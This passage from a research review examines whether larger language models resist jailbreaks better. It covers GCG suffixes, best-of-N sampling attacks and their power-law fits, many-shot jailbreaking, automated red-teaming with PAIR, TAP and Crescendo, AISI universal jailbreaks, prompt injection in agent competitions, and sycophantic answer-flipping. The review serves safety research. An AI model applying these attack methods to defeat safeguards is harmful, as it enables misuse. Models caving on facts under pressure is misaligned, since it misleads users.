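More recent tests on models that write full answers also find that larger models resist suffixes better, but most of these tests used a small attack budget. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tested a faster version of GCG on Google's Gemma 3 family. With 500 search steps, the attack succeeded 58 percent of the time on the 1-billion-parameter model, 34 percent on the 4-billion model, and never on the 12-billion model. It succeeded every time on the 270-million model, but that result means little because the model became incoherent under attack. The researchers counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and they did not test the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. They suggest that longer searches might still break the larger models.

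*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG on three models from different families, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Parameters | Success on harmful requests | Success on harmful coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

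GPT-OSS is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its developer, training data and safety training differ from those of the other two, so the drop to 4 percent could have several causes. The two smaller models differ widely on general harmful requests but are almost equal on coding requests, so the choice of requests can create or remove an apparent trend.

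Low success rates may also mean that the search is poor. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that designed better search algorithms. They raised the success rate from 48 to 80 percent against a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model that screens messages for safety. Their algorithms also worked for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, a model adversarially trained to resist such attacks. The best one succeeded 92 percent of the time on the 8-billion-parameter version and 100 percent of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model was no harder to break on this task when the attacker had ten times as much compute for it, roughly in line with its size.

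Reasoning models can also use more compute by reasoning for longer before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1 models. They contrast it with an earlier analysis in which models with more pre-training compute did worse on jailbreak benchmarks. In some of their tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. One method optimized the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model, which gives the attacker more freedom than choosing tokens. In many cases, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

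When another program repeatedly revised the prompt, longer reasoning reduced the attack's success on arithmetic but did not reliably do so on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues explain that an arithmetic answer is clearly right or wrong, whereas an attacker can often find a version of a harmful request that the safety policy does not clearly forbid. This looks like the divergence between facts and safety rules that the hypothesis predicts. However, it appears as reasoning time increases with model size held fixed, and part of it comes from unclear rules, which extra reasoning can't fix.

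Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open reasoning models can also benefit from longer reasoning. But they found that longer reasoning makes the models less robust when an attacker can see the intermediate reasoning.

Longer reasoning also helps less against strong gradient-based attacks. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that process both images and text. They found that extra computation when answering mainly helped models that were already fairly robust. One 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from it until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. Differences in model size did not explain their results.

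## Repeated sampling attacks

In a best-of-N attack, the attacker makes random surface changes to a harmful request, such as odd capitals or scrambled letters, and sends up to N versions to the model. The attack succeeds if any version gets a harmful answer. It requires only repeated queries, whereas using gradients to search for an adversarial suffix requires the model's weights. Some other attackers reword a request after reading each refusal, but a best-of-N attacker doesn't use earlier responses to choose the next version.

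The attack works partly because a model's output is random. A model that refuses a request 999 times may answer it on the thousandth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without changing the wording. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it chose tokens at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from a smaller test of this kind that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out.

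### Changing the request as well

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each to eight models. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every response it flagged. They counted partial help as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests for GPT-4o, 78 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers sent each request once without changes, the rates were 0.6 percent for Claude and zero for Gemini. With only 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 41 percent of requests for Claude and 50 percent for GPT-4o, where the total cost was $9.

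With 500 attempts, randomly changing the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the original wording, depending on the model. Random changes still worked when the researchers turned off nearly all the randomness in the model's output, though the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The successful prompts did not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent each one another 100 times, the prompts produced harmful answers about 30 percent of the time for text, 25 percent for images and 15 percent for audio. They also found no clear relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. A successful prompt usually raised the chance of a harmful answer, but not above the chance of a refusal.

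### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts roughly according to

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where the logarithm is natural and a and b are numbers fitted to each model. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, plotting −log(ASR) against N gives a straight line. The value of b determines how steep the line is, and a determines how high it is.

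Two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to estimate a and b. At N = 100 the success rate was 41 percent, so −log(ASR) is 0.89. At N = 10,000 it was 78 percent, so −log(ASR) is 0.25. A hundredfold increase in attempts therefore divided −log(ASR) by about 3.6. Since 100^0.28 is about 3.6, b is about 0.28, and a is 0.89 × 3.6, or about 3.2. At N = 1,000 the formula gives 3.2 × 1,000^(−0.28) ≈ 0.47, which corresponds to a success rate of about 62 percent.

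The same formula predicts that an attacker would need about 250 attempts per request to reach a 50 percent success rate, but nearly 3 million to reach 95 percent. The researchers tested predictions over a shorter range, using curves fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break, and the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly away from a straight line.

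### How easy and hard requests produce the curve

If every request were equally hard, the share that survived would shrink by the same factor with each attempt, which is exponential decay. The decay is not exponential when some requests are harder than others. Suppose a test has 310 requests. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is 10 percent for 160 of them, 1 percent for 80, 0.1 percent for 40, 0.01 percent for 20 and 0.001 percent for 10.

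| Attempts per request | Average number of requests that survive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 198 |
| 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | almost none |

Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase roughly halves the number of requests that have resisted every attempt. This is close to a power-law decline with an exponent of 0.3, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. The decline is slow because the attack soon succeeds on the easy requests and spends most of its later attempts on the hard ones.

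Feng and colleagues derive the power law from a smooth version of this mixture. If θ is the chance of success per attempt on one request, that request survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. This is close to 1 when θ is far below 1/N and close to 0 when θ is far above it, so the survivors are mostly requests with θ below about 1/N. The researchers assume that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of surviving requests is then approximately

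1 − ASR ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where α and β set the shape of the distribution and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A smaller α means that more of the requests are very hard, so the number of survivors falls more slowly. When ASR is close to 100 percent, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, and the formula matches the one from Hughes and colleagues with b = α.

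Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats the success rate observed on each request as its true θ, had an error of 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that never succeeded in the first 100 attempts never will. The Beta distribution instead assumes that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which some fraction of requests can never succeed, so the success rate levels off below 100 percent.

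### The dispute over the curve's shape

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a power law fits repeated attempts without an adversarial suffix, but that adding one can make the success rate rise much faster. They describe both cases with

1 − ASR ≈ Ck^(−ν)e^(−μk),

where k is the number of attempts and C, ν and μ are fitted numbers. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the model has a real chance of giving a harmful answer even to its safest request, μ is above zero and the exponential term eventually dominates. In the table above, this happens after 100,000 attempts, when only the 10 hardest requests matter.

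Under attack, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters clearly deviated from the power law, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to it. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law to begin with. He borrows a model from physics in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. Each request has its own barrier, B, and each random change to the request adds another of random height, h. The chance of a harmful answer is

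p = e^(−B − h/T),

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. When the barriers vary across requests as Biroli assumes, the exponent slowly increases with N. In his tests it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. His model, fitted to at most 100 random changes per request, predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

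Biroli attributes the crossover to exponential decay to the limited number of requests in a test. Once the attack has broken nearly all of them, the hardest one determines the curve, and the chance that any single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with repeated attempts. When he used smaller random subsets of his 400 requests, the exponential phase began earlier. By the same logic, adding a few even harder requests to the 310 in the example would delay that phase.

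Both explanations depend on the hardest requests. Halder and colleagues attribute the lowest chance of a harmful answer to how strongly the attack affects the model, whereas Biroli expects a larger collection of requests to include some with an even lower chance. But Halder and colleagues saw the crossover with optimized suffixes, and Biroli tested only random noise, mostly added to the numerical vectors that represent tokens. He shows that a limited set of requests can produce such a curve, but he doesn't show that this explains the curve Halder and colleagues found.

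His results also depend heavily on the judge. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the crossover came after about 100 attempts with one automated judge but did not come within 10,000 with a stricter one. People who checked a sample without seeing the judges' labels found that 14 percent of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by the stricter one. The early crossover therefore mostly reflects answers that people would not consider harmful.

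The power law summarizes the range that Hughes and colleagues measured reasonably well, but the prediction of 3 million attempts for Claude depends on a few very hard requests that no one has tested that many times. If the exponent rises as Biroli found, the attacker would need fewer attempts.

### Comparing larger and smaller models

Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many of their models, while a varied widely. When b is about 0.28, doubling a means an attacker needs about 12 times as many attempts (2^(1/0.28)) to reach any given success rate. One model can therefore take many more attempts to break than another, even though the attack's success rate approaches 100 percent on both.

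Similar slopes may reflect the requests more than the models. If the slope depends on how widely difficulty varies, models tested on the same 159 requests should have similar slopes as long as the same requests are difficult for each model. The difficulty rankings mostly agreed, with a typical correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between two models. The correlation was only 0.3 to 0.5 for a Llama model protected by circuit breaking, training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. In the online discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers noted that this defence also changed the slope slightly. Feng and colleagues report that slopes vary substantially when the attack and the judge vary too.

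The 2024 tests included larger and smaller models from the same company. Hughes and colleagues attacked them with up to 7,200 altered images or recordings of each request.

| Input | Larger sibling | Smaller sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Images | GPT-4o: 56% | GPT-4o mini: 67% |
| Images | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 25% | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 46% |
| Audio | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 59% | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 71% |

The larger model in each pair was more robust. If b were also about 0.28 here, an attacker would need roughly four, eight and five times as many attempts against the larger model to match the success rate on the smaller one. GPT-4o was also more robust than GPT-4o mini to text attacks. The attack success rate was close to 90 percent on GPT-4o mini after 3,000 attempts and 87 percent on GPT-4o after 7,200.

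These pairs are only weak evidence that size itself helps, because the companies have not published the models' sizes or shown that the models in each pair received the same training. Other pairs suggest that training matters a great deal. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had an attack success rate of 69.2 percent after 3,000 text attempts, well below GPT-4o mini's, and the researcher who reported this credited its reasoning training. The researchers' summary of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the attack succeeded on 92 percent of requests for Claude 3 Opus and 78 percent for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet did better even though it is probably smaller than Opus, which was the largest model of its generation.

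Open models have known sizes, and Angell and colleagues' test with unchanged requests includes two Llama models.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful answer when choosing the likeliest tokens | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 1.0% | 27.1% |
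| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger Llama model did better, but it comes from a different release. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 17.9 to 74.0 percent, a wider gap than that between the two Llamas. The ranking also changed with the number of attempts. Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 at first, but to more after 1,000 attempts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found that model rankings changed as the number of attempts increased. An automated judge scored the answers in Angell and colleagues' test, so some of the successes at 10,000 attempts may be false positives.

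*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, also from different releases. As a defence, both models were instructed to check each request before answering. The original best-of-N attack succeeded on 3 percent of requests for the smaller model and 2 percent for the larger one after 100 attempts. A stronger repeated attack succeeded on 67 and 22 percent, respectively. The larger model's advantage is clear only in the second test, because the defence left almost no successes to compare in the first.

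Biroli compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On a typical request, a single attempt succeeded about 5 percent of the time against the smaller model and 1 percent against the larger. But the attacks differed, because he chose the amount of noise separately for each model and used more on the smaller one. When he used equal noise on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on a typical request was about 1 percent with post-training and about 50 percent without it. That gap is much larger than the one between the two model sizes.

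An adaptive attack gives clearer evidence of a trend with model size. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that the average number of search rounds needed to break a Qwen2.5 model rose from 1.95 at 0.5 billion parameters to 55.61 at 32 billion, although the attack eventually broke every model. The result may not carry over to random changes, because the adaptive search improves with each round.

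*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) includes a sampling attack in its tests across several model families and sizes. Its main findings concern which attacks use compute most efficiently and which kinds of harm are easiest to elicit, not whether larger models resist better. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of size by running the same best-of-N attack on several models from one family with matched safety training. Evidence on the frontier models of 2026 is also lacking. Biroli tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, citing the cost of larger tests and closed models' terms of service, and the closed model Feng and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025.

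Angell and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then draw answers from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one, so an answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model counts as one hundredth of a success. This can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used the method to estimate how often models give sycophantic answers or make things up, so it could measure rare failures to defend both facts and safety rules across a family of models.

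## Attacks by people and by other models

A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, uses a refusal to plan its next message, whereas a best-of-N attacker learns nothing from one. If a model declines to help forge a prescription because forgery is illegal, a person might claim a legitimate purpose, or return to harmless questions and approach the subject over several messages.

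A language model can also carry out these attacks. In a typical automated attack, an attacking model sends a request to the target, and a judge model scores how close the reply came to the harmful answer. The attacking model then uses the reply and the score to revise the request. To succeed, it has to infer why the target refused and find another approach that still pursues the original goal. The result therefore depends on the attacker's ability as well as the target's robustness.

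### Early red teams

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and the workers did not know which one they were talking to. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

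The researchers tested four versions of each model. The first was close to a plain text predictor, and the second was also given example conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The third generated 16 replies and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the scoring model's ratings as the reward. Only the fourth became harder to attack as size increased. The third was the hardest to attack at every size, but it often avoided harm by giving evasive replies.

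The developer, the training method and the pool of attackers were the same for every model size, so this is unusually direct evidence that safety training can work better on larger models. But the larger models were also trained with larger scoring models. The attackers chose their own topics, so the models did not receive identical requests. About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the results mostly reflect the skill of a small group.

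Automated red teams appeared in the same year. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes training one model to write questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. The model's questions were about as varied and as difficult for the chatbot as those written by people. Fewer of them were offensive themselves (at most 19 percent, compared with 36 percent of the human questions), which suggests that people and models find different weaknesses.

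In 2024, researchers introduced many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits the long prompts that newer models can read. The attacker fills the prompt with hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. A few dialogues usually have no effect, but the chance of a harmful answer rises with their number, roughly following a power law. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers, reports that training models to resist the attack only raised the number of dialogues it needed. The attack also often worked better on larger models, perhaps because it exploits their greater ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is ordinarily useful.

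### Varying the attacker and the target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, varying the ability of both. The 29 targets ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3. Models with safety training often refuse to help with an attack, so they first trained the refusals out of 22 open models using about 1,500 harmful examples. This changed the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, by at most 4 percentage points.

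The attackers used four methods. PAIR revises a request after each reply, and TAP does the same with several versions at once, keeping the most promising. Crescendo starts a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request, backing up when the target refuses. PAP rewrites the request using different kinds of persuasion but does not adapt to the replies. Each method had 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers counted it as successful on a request if any attempt worked. For each pair of models, they used the result of the most successful method.

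An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62 percent, then fell quickly once the target's score was higher. An S-shaped (sigmoid) curve accounted for 83 percent of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83).

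That figure leaves out four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Three were Llama 2 models, which sometimes refuse even harmless requests. The fourth was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which appears to have had adversarial training. Removing the worst-fitting points makes any curve look better, and these four are also the clearest cases in which safety training did not track capability. The later Llama models in the study followed the general trend.

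To predict the result for a given pair, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)),

where a and t are the shares of MMLU-Pro questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly. The gap is zero when they score the same and negative when the target is ahead. The attack success rate s then follows

log(s / (1 − s)) = kδ + b,

where k sets how steeply success changes with the gap and b sets the success rate when the two are equal. The median curve across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so an attacker facing an equally capable target succeeds on about 31 percent of requests.

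The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, even though the researchers had not used those results to fit it. Attacks succeeded more often on a second set of requests, which covered more catastrophic harms, but the curves had the same general shape. Attackers' scores on subjects such as psychology predicted their success better than their scores in science and mathematics, and the researchers suspect that persuasiveness is the reason. Persuasiveness could plausibly also help an attacker argue a model out of a correct factual answer, but the study tested only harmful requests.

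### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues use the median curve to predict how well a human red team would do against future models. They assume the team would score 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro and not improve. Putting that score into the curve's formula gives these success rates.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 85% | 49% |
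| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The forecast also assumes that current automated attacks are reasonably similar to attacks by people. The researchers acknowledge that people reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, whereas these automated attacks start over with each request. The curve covers about 25 attempts per request, and a professional red team can make far more. Developers might also give future models more or less safety training than the median model had.

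As benchmark scores rise from 95 to 98 percent, predicted attack success falls from 11 to 2 percent, but faulty questions in the benchmark could account for part of that 3-point difference. A person can also use a strong open model as the attacker. The researchers therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears, because attackers' tools improve while a deployed model's capability stays the same.

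### Safeguards on real products

AISI's results look very different. Its experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Of the two systems released six months apart, one took 10 minutes to jailbreak and had a weakness that was already public, while the other took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

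AISI attributes robustness more to investment in defences than to capability. Its best evidence comes from tests of a single system, which Davies says took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The same underlying model handled both kinds of request, so its general capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies acknowledges that expert time is a rough measure, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

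Separate filters can make a product much harder to break than the model inside it. If an attack gets past a model's refusals 20 percent of the time and past an independent filter 5 percent of the time, it succeeds against the whole product 1 percent of the time. Removing the filter would raise the success rate to 20 percent without changing the model's own robustness. Developers often build filters for one category of harm, which helps explain why biological requests are so much better protected.

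A model's capability can also become a weakness when its filter is less capable. AISI gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or code that the model understands but the filter does not. With an open model, anyone running it can switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals, so the developer's investment in these defences gives much less protection.

The correlation AISI reports between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097) comes from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools such as shopping sites and medical records. The attacks had four kinds of goal, including getting prohibited information, leaking private data and making the agent take forbidden actions. Instructions hidden in material the agent read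 succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for direct messages. The competition therefore measured prompt injection and breaches of a company's rules as well as ordinary jailbreaks.

The researchers compared models by taking attacks that had worked on one model and trying them on the others. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5, which the researchers describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates. More reasoning made little consistent difference in the competition, although Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-preview was easiest for 40 human attackers to attack at its lowest reasoning setting.

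Tests from 2026 show the same unevenness between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. All four were frontier models tested under identical conditions, so the differences probably come more from their safeguards than from their general capability.

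Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released as recently as November 2026. It puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for a 50 percent chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Even these low rates would not stop a persistent attacker without another barrier, such as banning the account.

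Red teams have kept getting past models' safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in the spring the institute's red team got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. An earlier system had taken seven hours to break on biological misuse, but the two times do not show a trend because the harm, the product and the attackers' tools had all changed.

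### When a small model misunderstands the attack

Small open models rarely come with filters, so they give a clearer view of the model's own behaviour. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 ways of asking them, including a plain request. Across all the models, the rank correlation between parameter count and average attack success was +0.11, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value here means that larger models were easier to break.)

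Two attacks succeeded significantly more often on larger models. The correlation between model size and success rate was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which gradually alters jailbreaks written by people, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate set of instructions with an optimized suffix. The researchers also tested two larger models for comparison, one of them from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The success rates for that family show how much the trend depends on the attack.

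| Attack | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| PAIR | 78.6% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Crescendo | 30.0% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 45.7% |
| AutoDAN | 48.6% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |

The larger Qwen3 models refused more plain requests, yet SimpleAdaptive succeeded against the largest one almost every time. AutoDAN worked far less often on the 14-billion-parameter model than on any of the smaller ones, so even a significant trend may not continue.

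Wang and colleagues think that larger models are more vulnerable to complicated attacks because they understand them. Two MobiLlama models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 53 and 64 percent of plain requests, but the Crescendo attack succeeded on only 1 and 9 percent. When the researchers scored the replies for relevance, the model families that best resisted complicated attacks scored lowest. The small models had often lost track of the request. Attack success rates count this confusion as resistance, so small models look more robust than they are, and robustness can appear to decline with size.

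Scoring only the questions that a model refuses without an attack would remove part of this distortion. It would exclude more than half the questions for the two MobiLlama models, which answer those questions even without an attack. On the remaining questions, the models could still resist an attack because the prompt confuses them, so a researcher would also have to check that each model can follow an equally complicated harmless request.

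Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a trend in the other direction. They sent 250 fixed prompts to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (correlation −0.64). With only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 12 percent of the time (p = 0.12). Passing the usual 5 percent threshold would take a correlation of about 0.79 in either direction, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

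The result also depends on what counts as harm. The judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models tested, and the researchers had not yet validated its labels against human ones. It rated 29.1 percent of replies as at least partly harmful but only 2.6 percent as fully harmful. Using the published rates for fully harmful replies alone changes the correlation from −0.64 to about +0.3. The new figure is no more reliable, since each model gave only 1 to 22 such replies, but the change of sign shows that the data are weak evidence for a trend in either direction. Three of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters come from different developers or releases and had overall rates of 17.2, 29.2 and 62.0 percent, a wider spread than size could explain.

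### Why the trends disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate attackers of fixed ability from attackers that improve along with their targets. If three generations of models score 50, 70 and 90 percent on MMLU-Pro, Panfilov and colleagues' median curve predicts that an attacker that always scores 70 percent will succeed less often against each new generation, while an attacker whose score rises with the target's will not.

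| Target's score | Success of an attacker fixed at 70% | Success of an attacker who matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 31% |
| 70% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 4% | 31% |

Both columns come from the same curve, so robustness against a fixed attacker can rise steeply without any gain in practice. AISI's experts are closer to the second column because they develop new methods and use automated tools as defences improve. AISI's finding that every system can be broken therefore doesn't contradict the sigmoid. The finding doesn't confirm the sigmoid either, because AISI's experts work until they succeed, while Panfilov and colleagues stop after about 25 attempts.

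The results also depend on which models were compared. Ganguli and colleagues compared sizes within one family that had the same kind of safety training, so they could detect an effect of size. The agent competition included only frontier models, from companies with different safeguards. Capability can explain little of the variation in robustness among models of similar capability, even if it matters a great deal across a wider range. Panfilov and colleagues covered a much wider range, but their more capable targets also tend to be newer and may have had better safety training. Their curve shows that capability predicts robustness among those models, but it doesn't show that capability causes it.

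AISI's times are for whole products, including filters, whereas the tests of small open models cover only the models. A larger model could refuse more reliably but be part of a product that is easier to break because its developer spent less on filters, and the opposite is also possible.

Comparisons of how well models defend facts and safety rules depend on whether the attackers improve. A scripted objection such as "I think that's wrong" stays the same whether the model has 1 billion parameters or a trillion, but safety teams look for better attacks whenever a model becomes harder to break. Even if both tests allowed the same number of attempts, this difference could make the two kinds of robustness appear to diverge with scale.

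## Testing whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects

The most common test of whether a model defends a fact is a short scripted conversation.

1. Ask a question with a known answer, such as the capital of Australia.
2. Keep the question if the model answers correctly.
3. Object ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") or state a wrong answer ("I think it's Sydney").
4. Ask for the answer again.
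5. Compare the two answers.

A model that still answers Canberra after the user objects has held. If it switches to Sydney, it has flipped, and if it withdraws Canberra without committing to another answer, it has retracted. Running the same script on questions the model first got wrong makes a fourth outcome possible, a correction, in which the model switches to the right answer.

Retractions are the hardest of these to recognise. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) rechecked replies that a judge model had marked as retractions. They found that 50 to 99 percent, depending on the model tested, were responses to the wording of the objection instead. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might answer that it had no friends. When the researchers counted retractions as flips, one small model appeared to give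 way more often to emotional objections than to plain ones. Counting only flips reversed the result.

The question also needs a right answer. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates opinion sycophancy, which concerns tastes, values and viewpoints, from factual sycophancy, which concerns verifiable claims. Only factual sycophancy is relevant to whether models defend facts. A user may reasonably want an assistant to adapt to their tastes, but agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia is an error.

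### Stubborn, gullible and correctable models

Suppose three models each answer 100 true-or-false questions, get 60 right and 40 wrong, and then face an objection to every answer.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | All answers changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 9 of 60 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 15 | 57 |
| Gullible | 27 of 60 (45%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 45 | 51 |
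| Correctable | 9 of 60 (15%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 45 | 87 |

Telling the gullible, stubborn and correctable models apart takes two measures, both of which could be called the "flip rate". The share of all answers that changed is the same for the gullible and correctable models, and the share of right answers abandoned is the same for the stubborn and correctable models.

Real models differ just as much. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) asked five models whether 304 pieces of reasoning about cause and effect were valid or flawed. Chang followed every answer, correct or not, with a message suggesting that the model was probably mistaken and should think again.

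| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 33% | 98% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 100% | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 65% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76% | 5% | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 100% | 62% | 87% |

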